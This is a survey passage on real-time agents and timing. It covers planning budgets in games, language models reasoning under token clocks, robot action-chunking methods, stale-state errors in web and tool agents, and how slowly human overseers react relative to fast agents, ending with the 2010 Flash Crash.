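Under the main rule, the gate's expected score in Hex was 0.58. The best hand-written strategy, which always used the largest budget, scored 0.46, and the best fixed budget scored 0.43. In Go, the gate scored 0.59, against 0.51 for a fixed 64 simulations and 0.50 for a common Go-program strategy that spends most of its time in the middle of the game. With little time on the clock, the gate mostly chose the smallest search budget, and with more time it spread its choices across all four budgets. One trained gate handled all of these clock settings, so a designer would not have to tune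 for each one separately.

### Moving the agent to a second processor

All of this training took place in a simulator that paused while the planner ran. To imitate the delay, the program made the reflex moves first and then applied the planner's action. An agent trained this way could fail in a game that does not pause if the search took longer than the simulated delay.

The researchers tested this by running the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another, without retraining. They tried three games, three types of processor and five speeds from 8 to 12 frames per second. At nine frames per second, scores on all three processors stayed close to those in simulation.

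On the H100, a search took 122 milliseconds on average, and 95% of searches finished within 205 milliseconds, well under the 444 milliseconds that a four-frame budget allows. In Tetris, the H100 missed 0.014% of its deadlines at every speed. The A40, an older and slower processor, missed 0.046% at 8 frames per second but 51% at 12.

Deadlines were harder to meet in Pac-Man. At 12 frames per second, the A100 missed 30% of them and even the H100 missed 4%. The score fell more gradually than you would expect from these miss rates, probably because the reflex policy keeps playing when a plan is late.

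The game on the other processor was still a program, and the planner had an exact copy of its rules. A robot's planner has no exact copy of the world, so it cannot reliably predict where three reflex moves will lead. The researchers name planners with learned models as the next step.

### Measuring a language model's time in tokens

A language model reasons one token at a time, and reasoning for longer usually gives a better answer to a hard problem. Language models are therefore natural candidates for training in how long to think, but few developers train them for it. *Real-Time Reasoning Gym*, the test environment from *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, measures how models perform without this training.

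It contains three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, the food disappears after a while. In Overcooked, the agent prepares soup in a kitchen with a scripted partner. The game advances one step each time the model has generated a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the agent takes a default action, which is to keep moving in Freeway and Snake and to stand still in Overcooked.

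Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results reproducible. The same model can take twice as long on a busy server or a slower chip, and a score in seconds would include that difference. The time a model needs to write an answer is also nearly proportional to the number of tokens in it. The researchers fitted a line to the total running time and total token count of their games with DeepSeek models. The line had a slope of 0.047 seconds per token and explained 99.9% of the variation in running time.

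The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because totals over a whole game average out slow and fast responses, and a real-time agent can lose a game because of one slow response. Treating time as proportional to tokens written also ignores the time the model spends reading its input, which is negligible when it writes 8,000 tokens but may not be when it writes 50.

The researchers compared two simple agents. The *reactive* agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose an action at every step. The *planning* agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before producing a series of actions. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three games at medium difficulty, with 32 runs per game and setting. The times are calculated from the measured 0.047 seconds per token.

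| Tokens per game step | Approximate time per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent is best when the game is slow and nearly useless when it is fast. In one game of Snake, it planned a sound route, but the snake had moved by the time the agent followed the route, and it hit a wall. The reactive agent always answers within a step, so its score is the same at every speed, but that score falls from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

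Cutting off R1's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, to make it react quickly, gave an average score of 0.01, because R1 had rarely reached a decision by then and so took no useful action. Asking R1 to write a program that plays the game worked well in Freeway, where a standard search algorithm finds the best path. This approach did poorly in Snake and Overcooked, which have no such simple solution.

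### Two models at once

AgileThinker, the method in the last column of the table, runs both models in parallel. R1 reasons without interruption about a position that may be several steps old. Near the end of each step, V3 reads the latest position and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action. In Snake at 8,000 tokens per step, V3 works best with a budget of about 2,000 tokens, so R1 writes about 6,000 more tokens in each step before V3 begins to read.

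This lets the agent use reasoning that is unfinished and partly out of date. If R1's reasoning includes a warning that eating the nearest food would trap the snake, the warning is still useful after the snake has moved two squares.

AgileThinker's advantage could come from having the computing power of two models. To test this, the researchers made the two models take turns on the same total number of tokens. The scores were 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 when the models ran in parallel. All of these scores are far above the planning agent's at that speed and above the reactive agent's, so most of the advantage comes from dividing the work.

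The advantage also held when the games ran in real time, with one step every six minutes. AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked, while the reactive agent scored 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57. The test was real-time only in the sense that the games didn't wait for the agent, and people would find the pace very slow.

AgileThinker requires access to the planning model's reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not reveal. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers built a reduced version in which the fast model receives only the planner's finished answer. In the game Freeway, at the faster setting of 4,000 tokens per step, this version scored 0.26, against 0.05 for planning alone and 0.12 for reacting alone. At the slower setting of 16,000 tokens, it scored 0.70, below the 0.76 of a single Gemini model with a limit on its thinking.

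The designer of AgileThinker still decides in advance how to divide the time, and the best division differed between games. V3 needed about 5,000 tokens per step in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games.

### Training a language model while the game runs

Schneider and colleagues instead train one model to decide when to stop reasoning and act. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, and versions of Frogger and Snake that advance after every 50 to 400 tokens. Each game has four tasks with different goals, three used for training and one used only for testing. In Frogger, for example, the model trained on crossing the road and was tested on crossing and coming back.

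A language model can decide at every token whether to keep reasoning or output its action, so it needs no separate gate. Its choice can depend on what it has worked out so far, whereas a search gate chooses a budget in advance. In ordinary training, the game pauses until the model acts. Schneider and colleagues combine three changes to this setup.

The model trains on real-time data from games that keep running while it thinks. If it has not produced an action by the next step, the game advances without one. A model that thinks too long while a car approaches loses the reward, and learns from that.

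In ordinary training, a model receives a new observation only after it has acted. Here, the program inserts each new state of the game into the text while the model is still reasoning. A model that has decided to step forward can then change its decision if a car reaches that square.

*A curriculum of rising time pressure.* Training starts with a slow game and speeds it up on a fixed schedule. The number of tokens per update at training step $n$ is

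$$\Delta_n = \Delta_{\text{start}} \cdot \rho^{\lfloor n/40 \rfloor}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{end}}}{\Delta_{\text{start}}}\right)^{40/640}$$

The schedule starts at 1,600 tokens and reaches its target after 640 training steps, so the model can learn to play well before it has to play fast. If the target is 50 tokens, $\rho$ is about 0.81, and the time available shrinks by about a fifth every 40 steps. Halfway through training, the game advances every 283 tokens.

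Schneider and colleagues added the changes one after another in Snake and measured the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, at three speeds:

| Training | Training tasks, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | Unseen task, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time data | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
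| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + curriculum | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a game that keeps running while the agent reasons is the simplest change and brings the biggest improvement. It accounts for nearly all of the gain on the unseen task at the fastest speed. Seeing new observations while reasoning helps greatly at 200 tokens per update on the training tasks but little at the faster speeds. The curriculum then raises the scores at 100 and 50 tokens from about 0.6 to 0.90 and 0.85. Because the changes were added in a single order, we can't tell from the table whether the curriculum would work as well without the extra observations.

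Across both games, the model trained in an environment that paused while it thought lost at least 97% of its reward when the environment sped up from one update every 400 tokens to one every 50. The fully trained model lost 18% on the training tasks and 31% on unseen tasks.

The strongest alternative was a model that Schneider and colleagues trained with a fixed cap on its reasoning, so that it always acted before the game advanced. A similar cutoff had failed with R1, but this model could learn to work within the cap. It did as well as the full method at 400 tokens per update, but its reward on the training tasks was 43% lower at 50.

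The two models fail for different reasons. Schneider and colleagues separate *logic errors*, in which the agent chooses a fatal action, from *real-time errors*, in which the game kills the agent before it acts. On the unseen Frogger task, they found:

| Training | Won at 400 tokens | Won at 50 tokens | Logic errors at 50 tokens | Real-time errors at 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 49.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
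| Fixed cap on reasoning | 97.2% | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Full method | 94.6% | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The model trained in an environment that waits for it never made a bad move, but when the environment updated every 50 tokens, it always moved too late. The capped model was never late but usually chose the wrong move. The full method carries some risk of both errors. The capped model thinks for the same amount on every move, whereas the model trained with the full method can think while it waits in a safe lane, then move quickly in traffic.

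Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, which earned an average of only 18% of the available reward on the unseen tasks. This was a harsh test of the method, because AgileThinker's two models were both small and had been trained in environments that wait for the agent to act. They also had at most a few hundred tokens per step, compared with thousands in the original.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model in two-dimensional games with a handful of actions, and that they measured time in tokens. The curriculum also requires the trainer to set the world's speed, which is possible in a simulator but not with real traffic or falling objects. The schedule ends at a chosen target speed, so the results do not show that one trained model could cope with a speed it did not know in advance.

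### Everyday tasks while the clock runs

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on everyday tasks in a simulated phone with twelve apps, including messages, email, a calendar and a taxi service. It has 800 tasks written by people and another 320 made by adding disturbances or extra agents to existing tasks. New messages can arrive at any time, and the phone's clock advances by however long the model takes to respond.

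One group of tasks, called Time, depends directly on that clock. In one example, the agent must ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A checking program compares every change the agent makes with the correct sequence and requires timed actions to fall within a set window.

Reasoning has the opposite of its usual effect on the Time tasks. Froger and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at three of its several levels of reasoning effort. The Execution tasks in this comparison require a long series of correct actions without time pressure.

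| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Execution tasks completed | Time tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

To find out how much of this was due to slowness, the researchers reran the Time tasks and treated the models' responses as instantaneous. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore do about a third of the tasks but had failed them because it took too long. It failed the other two thirds even with no delay. Some of those tasks require several actions at nearly the same moment, which was impossible because the test's software let the agent make only one call at a time.

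Unlike the game experiments, *Gaia2* counts the time the model takes to respond, so its scores depend on the speed of the servers running the model as well as on the model itself. This makes the scores closer to what a user would experience but harder to reproduce. The software also passes on new messages only between the model's responses, so a model that reasons for a minute can't receive a colleague's reply during that time. Schneider and colleagues changed this usual arrangement in training.

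Froger and colleagues conclude that agents should think briefly about routine steps and longer about hard ones. They tested models as companies had released them, with no training on the phone's clock, so their results show that agents need this skill but not that training would teach it.

The public scores are also old. As of June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dated from 30 September 2025. Meta submitted every entry itself, and the best score on the Time tasks was 8.5%, from Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The nearest comparison for a current model is Tang and colleagues' test on live websites, where GPT-6 Astra completed about half of the tasks. Those tasks differ too much from Gaia2's for the scores to show how much agents have improved at meeting deadlines.

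## Robots driven by slow models

A trainer can pause a game of Snake while a model reasons, but not a falling cup or a robot arm in mid-swing. An arm under position control can wait for the model, because it holds its pose until the next command. But a motor under force control keeps pushing, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. Pausing can cause problems even for an arm that can stop safely. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that pauses change how the robot moves, which puts the model in situations its training data did not cover.

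Motors also need commands far more often than a large model can produce them. Many robots now run *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Robots that use Physical Intelligence's π0 family of VLAs take 50 commands per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. The inference times below come from Black and colleagues, Agouzoul's *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026).

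| Model | Graphics processor | Inference time | Same time in 20 ms control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, first stage only | RTX 4090 | 46 ms | 2.3 |
| π0.5 | RTX 4090 | 76 ms | 3.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | RTX 4090 | 80 ms | 4.0 |
| OpenVLA, optimized for speed | A100 | 321 ms | 16 |
| SmolVLA | RTX 3090 | 405 ms | 20 |

The model causes only part of the delay. Black and colleagues measured a total delay of 139 milliseconds on a mobile robot. The model took 97 milliseconds, and the network, image resizing and other overhead took the rest. For π0, Agouzoul lists estimates of 53 milliseconds on a computer mounted on the robot and 273 milliseconds on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. These estimates come from the theoretical limits of the hardware and are probably optimistic. The estimate for the whole model on an RTX 4090 is 31 milliseconds, but the first stage alone took 46 in practice.

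### Early evidence from a robot arm

Before robots ran such large models, researchers had found that small delays matter. In *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018), Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues trained a UR5 industrial arm to move its fingertip to random targets using two of its joints. The reward was higher when the fingertip was closer to the target.

The arm sends sensor readings every 8 milliseconds and accepts motor commands at the same rate. Between a reading and the resulting movement, the data must cross the network, the program must build an observation and compute an action, and the command must travel back to the arm's controller. A simulator can run these steps one after another, but on the real arm Mahmood and colleagues ran them in parallel. One thread read the sensors, another sent commands, a third checked safety limits and prepared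 observations, and a fourth ran the policy and the learning algorithm.

They also advise sending each action before making a learning update, as Reactive SARSA does. Their experiments did not test this advice, because their algorithm learned only once every few episodes, between episodes. They did test different delays and times between actions, with five training runs per setting. The standard setup used a cable and chose a new action every 40 milliseconds.

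| Change to the standard setup | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Wi-Fi instead of a cable | Much worse |
| Random delay averaging 80 ms before each new action | Much worse |
| Random delay averaging 2 ms before each motor command | Almost no learning |
| New action every 8 ms | Worse |
| New action every 80 ms | Better |
| New action every 160 ms | Much worse |

Readings arrived between 7.8 and 8.6 milliseconds apart over the cable and between 0.2 and 127 milliseconds apart over Wi-Fi. The agent received its previous action as an input, which helps with a constant delay, but it could not know how long each random delay would be.

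The 2-millisecond result is surprising because a far longer delay to the agent's actions did less damage. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that late motor commands may also disturb the operation of the robot itself. If so, the result mostly reflects this arm's controller, which relies on a steady stream of commands.

The results for action timing are easier to explain. A command took two or three sensor packets, or about 16 to 24 milliseconds, to have its strongest effect on the motors. An agent that acts every 8 milliseconds therefore chooses its next action before it can observe the effect of the last one. Longer intervals also let the arm build up speed, because the program repeats each command until a new one is ready.

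### Learning Atari games through a camera and a joystick

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns entirely in real time. Three small motors move an unmodified Atari joystick and press its button, while a camera films a five-inch screen. The game runs without pausing for the agent, in an Atari emulator on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Because the camera is the agent's only sensor, the screen also shows the reward as coded markers beside the game.

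The whole system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to a change on the screen, similar to a person's reaction time. This delay is about five frames at the agent's 30 frames per second, and it does not include the time a neural network needs to choose an action. The agent sends each action before learning from the previous one, as Travnik and colleagues proposed. Its network also receives a running summary of its recent actions, a compact version of the pending actions in the augmented state.

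The agent trained on six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in runs of five and a half hours. Javed and colleagues repeated each game at least four times, for a total of about 145 hours without human intervention. Rewards rose in all six games and were consistent across runs. The study does not show how much the delay reduces performance, because the researchers left the comparison with agents trained in simulation to future work.

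In a second experiment, the trained policies ran on another robot of the same design and did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept missing it by a small margin. In two of the games, the agent continued learning on the new robot and improved. A policy that acts with a delay has to learn the exact length of that delay, which can differ between robots of the same design.

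The robot also has a default behavior that the learning agent does not control. If the current in a motor rises too high, a fast separate loop makes the motor hold its position and briefly switches off its force. Javed and colleagues call this a reflex. The reflex kept the agent from damaging the motors while it was still exploring.

### Blocking and concurrent control

Under blocking control, the robot stops to compute, so the turn-taking assumption holds as long as nothing else moves. Concurrent control lets the robot work faster, but it was harder to learn for the models in *PI-QT-Opt*.

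That comparison took place in a simulated kitchen with 17 objects. The 272 tasks had the form "move object A near object B", and the researchers used 246 of them for training. One of the two learning algorithms also trained its network to predict what would happen next. This extra training raised success rates by a similar amount under both schemes, with no clear extra benefit for the robot that computed while moving.

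All the real-robot tests in the study used concurrent control, so they do not show whether a blocking policy would have completed more tasks.

### Action chunks

Staggered inference could keep a robot supplied with actions from a slow model, but it requires running several copies of a large model at once. Roboticists have mostly adopted *action chunking*, in which one inference produces a sequence of future actions. For example, π0.5 outputs 50 actions, or one second of movement, and the robot typically carries out about half before switching to a new chunk.

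Let $H$ be the number of actions in a chunk, $s$ the number the robot carries out before switching, and $d$ the inference delay in control steps. A larger $s$ makes inference less frequent but leaves the robot relying on each observation for longer. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give the average age of the observation behind an action as

$$d + \frac{s-1}{2}$$

The first action starts $d$ steps after the camera image and the last one $s-1$ steps later. With a delay of 6 steps at 50 commands per second, this gives:

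| Actions carried out per chunk | Time spent waiting under blocking control | Average age of the observation | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 170 ms | 220 ms |
| 12 | 33% | 230 ms | 340 ms |
| 25 | 19% | 360 ms | 600 ms |
| 40 | 13% | 510 ms | 900 ms |

With 40 actions per chunk, the robot rarely waits, but it may reach for a cup where the cup was 0.9 seconds ago.

Asynchronous execution removes the waiting by starting the next inference while the robot still has old actions to carry out, which requires $s + d \le H$. The observations are no fresher, so the first $d$ actions of the new chunk are out of date when it arrives, and the robot skips them. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example with 12 predicted actions and a delay of 4 steps, where the robot carries out only the last 8 actions, which are the furthest from the observation.

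Asynchronous execution also creates a problem where two chunks meet. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Either path avoids the obstacle, but switching halfway makes the arm jerk. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes this as a jump between two valid continuations of the same past. Averaging the two chunks is worse, because the average path runs into the obstacle.

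### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's *real-time chunking* makes each new chunk continue the movement already under way. It works with existing models without retraining. Using their settings for π0.5, with 50 actions per chunk and a delay of 6 steps, the method goes as follows:

1. Twenty-five steps after the previous inference began, a background process takes the latest observation and starts the next one. The old chunk still has 25 actions left.
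2. The program forecasts the delay as the longest of the last ten it measured, here 6 steps. The robot will carry out the next 6 old actions in any case, so the program sets them as the target for the first 6 actions of the new chunk.
3. The other 19 old actions also serve as targets, but with less and less weight.
4. The last 25 actions of the new chunk extend beyond the old one and have no target.
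5. The model generates the new chunk from the latest observation, steering towards the targets.
6. As soon as the chunk is ready, the robot continues from its seventh action.

The weights in step 3 are

$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i} - 1}{e - 1}, \qquad c_i = \frac{H - s - i}{H - s - d + 1}$$

where $i$ counts the actions of the new chunk from zero. The seventh action has a weight of 0.88, the sixteenth 0.19 and the twenty-fifth about 0.001. The new chunk therefore begins close to the old plan and can depart from it later if the observation calls for a change.

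Step 5 relies on the way these models generate actions. In *flow matching*, the model starts from random numbers and turns them into a sequence of actions in a few steps, five in this case. Let $A$ be the unfinished chunk at stage $\tau$, which runs from 0 to 1, and let $v$ be the direction in which the network would change it. The network's current estimate of the finished chunk is

$$\hat{A} = A + (1 - \tau)\,v$$

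Real-time chunking compares $\hat{A}$ with the old actions $Y$ and adds a correction to $v$ in the direction that most quickly reduces the weighted squared difference:

$$-\nabla_A\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i W_i\,\lVert Y_i - \hat{A}_i \rVert^2$$

Image generators use the same technique, called inpainting, to fill a hole in a picture so that it matches the rest. Black and colleagues capped the strength of the correction because a strong one made the actions diverge with so few denoising steps. Computing the correction raises π0.5's inference time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

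They first tested the method on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. The simulator uses force control, so the robots cannot hold still while they compute. Each chunk had 8 actions, and the delay ranged from 0 to 4 steps. Real-time chunking performed best under delay, and its lead grew as the delay increased. Averaging overlapping chunks did poorly even with no delay.

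The real-world tests used two-armed robots and six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. The researchers ran 480 episodes, some with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Robots using real-time chunking lost no throughput at either added delay, while the blocking robot's throughput fell steadily. Two versions of averaging made the arms shake so much that they triggered the robots' protective stop. Robots using real-time chunking also completed tasks faster than the blocking robot even after the researchers subtracted its pauses, which suggests that they made fewer mistakes.

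Little in these tasks moves unless the robot moves it, and in all but the candle task the robot could retry until time ran out. The results show that a robot can cope with a delay of about 300 milliseconds when most changes come from its own movement.

### Training for the delay

Later methods prepare the model for delay during training instead of correcting its actions during inference. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) pick a random delay for each training example, give the model the correct actions for that many steps, and train it to predict only the rest. On the robot, the model receives the actions already under way in the same form, so its predictions need no correction. This reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds.

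In simulation, the trained version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more and very slightly worse at shorter delays. On real robots building cardboard boxes and making espresso, the two were about equally successful and fast, and both were faster than blocking control. However, the trained version needs a good estimate of the deployment delay, and it uses only the actions the robot will certainly carry out. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) brings back a gradual transition. One version of its method reduced jerk by 9.6% at high delays, and another solved 80.9% of simulated tasks, compared with 81.5% for the trained version.

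These methods make the chunks fit together, but the model still works from an old image. VLASH calculates where the robot's joints will be when the new actions start and gives the model that position, but it doesn't account for changes in the surroundings. *FutureRTC* (2026) and *EagleVLA* (2026) therefore train an extra module to predict the surroundings as well. This is the idea behind Delayed-Q, and like Delayed-Q, it works less well when the future is hard to predict.

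*Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) combines a current camera image with an older memory from a slower part of the model. During training, the researchers vary the memory's age at random and give that age to the model as an input, much as Ramstedt and colleagues add the current delay to the state. *RAVEL* (2026) instead shortens the delay by keeping a rolling queue of half-finished actions and refining them a little on every control step.

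Another method, A2C2, leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small network that corrects each action using the latest observation. It outperformed VLASH and both versions of real-time chunking in Agouzoul's independent comparison. On simulated physics tasks with an 8-step delay, robots using A2C2 solved more than 90%, while robots that simply switched chunks solved fewer than 40%.

The methods ranked differently on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. These are approximate success rates:

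| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple switching | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking, original | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, trained for delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The VLASH figures are an upper limit because the test gave it the robot's true future position. A2C2 always received current observations, as it would on a real robot, but it needed 1.75 times as much computation per chunk as simple switching. Real-time chunking did much worse here than on Black, Galliker and Levine's robots. This test used a different model, and the simulated arm carried out all 50 actions of each chunk instead of about half. Real-time chunking depends on leftover actions from the old chunk, so this setup may have hurt its performance.

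### Moving targets

Objects in the standard LIBERO tasks stay still until the arm touches them. Wen and colleagues made four tasks with moving objects, in which a robot drops a package into a moving basket, sets a bowl on a moving plate, picks up a bowl from a moving cabinet, or opens a drawer in a moving cabinet. They tested three widely used models that succeed almost every time when nothing moves.

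At a target speed of 10 centimeters per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Acting on old observations did the most harm in tasks that require precision, such as placing a bowl in the center of a narrow plate, while pauses did the most harm in tasks that require continuous motion. A chunking method that removes the pauses can therefore help much more in some tasks than in others.

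The robot can also start a new inference as soon as the last one ends and carry out only $d$ actions from each chunk. The observation is then $(3d-1)/2$ steps old on average. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and a command every 50, that is 125 milliseconds, compared with 200 for a robot that carries out five actions per chunk. The target moves 1.25 centimeters in the first case and 2 in the second. If inference takes longer than five steps, the robot that carries out five actions per chunk has the newer observations on average. Running the model constantly also uses computing power that several robots might otherwise share.

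The best choice therefore depends on the task, the model and the hardware, and testing every combination would take many experiments. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to a small set of measurements and used it to predict the success rate for other delays and chunk settings. The predictions were typically off by 5.7% to 7.8%, depending on the model. That is accurate enough to rule out a bad configuration, but not to choose between two similar ones.

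## Deployed software agents: stale information and slow overseers

A robot that relies on an old camera image may reach for a basket that has moved. Software agents make the same kind of mistake with files, prices and web pages, which can change while a language model reasons. They are also hard to supervise. An agent that takes a few seconds to choose an action is slow compared with changes in a stock price, but much faster than a person who has to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the agent.

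### Checking, then acting

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket if it costs less than $200.

| Time | Web page | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a price of $189 | Reads the page and starts reasoning |
| 5 s | Raises the price to $229 | Still reasoning about $189 |
| 8 s | Shows the "Buy" button in the same place | Clicks "Buy" |
| 9 s | Charges $229 | Reads the receipt |

The agent read the price correctly and drew the right conclusion from it, but the price changed before the agent clicked. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error, and it long predates language models. An ordinary program makes the same error if it checks that a file is safe, then opens the file by name after someone has put a different file under that name.

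*Atomicity for Agents* states the condition for web agents precisely. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page at the check and $s_u$ its state at the use, and let $\mathsf{Bind}(a, s)$ be the button or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The error occurs when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \mathsf{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathsf{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

The second part excludes harmless changes. A rotating banner changes the page but not the ticket, so the click still does what the agent intended.

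Web pages can change in three ways that matter to an agent. An element can move or disappear, as on the Forbes homepage, where a late-loading advertisement covers part of the article, so a click meant for the article opens the ad. A value can change while the button next to it stays the same, as in the ticket example. A step can also expire. If a login code lasts 30 seconds and the agent needs 40 to enter it, every attempt will fail.

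*Atomicity for Agents* tested 10 popular open-source browser agents on real websites and on synthetic pages that change on a schedule. It found errors across the agents caused by acting on an outdated page. The scheduled changes show that such errors can happen, but they do not measure how often they happen in everyday use.

In the study's remedy, a small program records changes to the page while the agent plans. Just before the agent acts, the program checks for any change that could affect the action. If it finds one, it cancels the action and tells the user. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. If ticket prices change at random once every 10 minutes on average, an agent that takes 8 seconds would buy at an outdated price about 13 times in 1,000 purchases. With a tenth of a second, the expected number falls to 0.17 in 1,000.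 The improvement could be smaller if a hostile page times its changes to follow the check.

The gap also exists between an agent's calls to other software. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software, each with at least two calls. They counted by hand 56 tasks in which an early step read something and a later step assumed it had not changed. A task counted whether or not anything changed, so the figure measures exposure to the error, not how often it happened.

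They tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector, which judged pairs of calls from their descriptions, caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. *Fusing* the two calls into one shortened the gap between the check and the use the most, by removing the model's reasoning between them. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

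With all three remedies together, the share of runs that contained the error fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks counts once, that is a drop from about eight tasks to about five, a difference too small to show a reliable effect. The 12% is also far below the share of plans that were vulnerable (55 of 66), and the paper does not explain the difference. There is still little research on this type of error. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, lists only two papers on it, *Mind the Gap* and one on browser agents.

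An outdated reading can also cause errors much later, because a language-model agent keeps the results of earlier calls in its working text, and a file it read an hour ago still influences its reasoning. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tests this with a benchmark of 40 question-answering tasks. The benchmark changes a fact in a file, such as a date or a name, lets the agent read the altered version, and then restores the original. An agent that continues to rely on what it read will probably give the wrong answer. A check just before acting would not help if it covers only the button or file that the action uses, and not the older facts behind the decision. Adding new observations while the model reasons, as Schneider and colleagues did in training, would help only if some program detects the change and reports it.

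### The overseer's reaction time

A person overseeing an agent also observes, decides and acts, but far more slowly. Let $T$ be the time the person needs to notice a mistake and stop the agent, $\Delta$ the time between the agent's actions, and $N$ the number of agents making the same mistake. The agents take

$$\frac{N\,T}{\Delta}$$

more actions before the correction takes effect. If a review takes 5 minutes and the agent acts every 2 seconds, that is 150 actions. For 1,000 agents it is 150,000.

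The overseer faces the real-time problem too. For the overseer, the agent is part of an environment that keeps changing, and the overseer's decisions take effect 150 steps late. The default action is whatever the agent does next, whereas in the Game Boy experiments it was to press nothing.

Hiring more reviewers, like staggering inference processes, increases throughput but doesn't shorten the delay for each action. Ten reviewers can check ten times as many actions, but each review still takes 5 minutes. Reviewing every action is also impractical. A thousand agents that each act every 2 seconds produce 500 actions a second, so even at 10 seconds per review, 5,000 people would have to be reviewing at any moment.

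The formula counts actions, and harm need not grow at the same rate. Most of the 150 actions may be harmless or easy to undo. But an early mistake can make later ones worse, as when an agent copies a wrong figure into a hundred documents that other agents then use. Speed and number determine how much an agent could do before anyone intervenes.

### Markets, 2010 and 2012

Stock markets had this problem before language models existed. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), is the official account of the "Flash Crash." Share indices already down more than 4% that day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes.

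Chilton (2010) recounts in *Crash Cart* that one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion, on the nervous afternoon of the flash crash. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought that no single culprit caused the crash. The contracts, called E-Minis, follow the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, their price fell 5% in four and a half minutes, and at one point 27,000 contracts changed hands in 14 seconds. At that pace, more than 100,000 contracts would have changed hands before a supervisor who needed a minute to react could do anything.

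The exchange's software stopped the fall by pausing E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilized, but market depth, the number of offers to buy and sell near the current price, remained much lower than before. The software is designed to interrupt a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price drops to a set level, so that each sale can trigger the next. FIA, a futures industry association, explains that traders can submit new orders during the pause.

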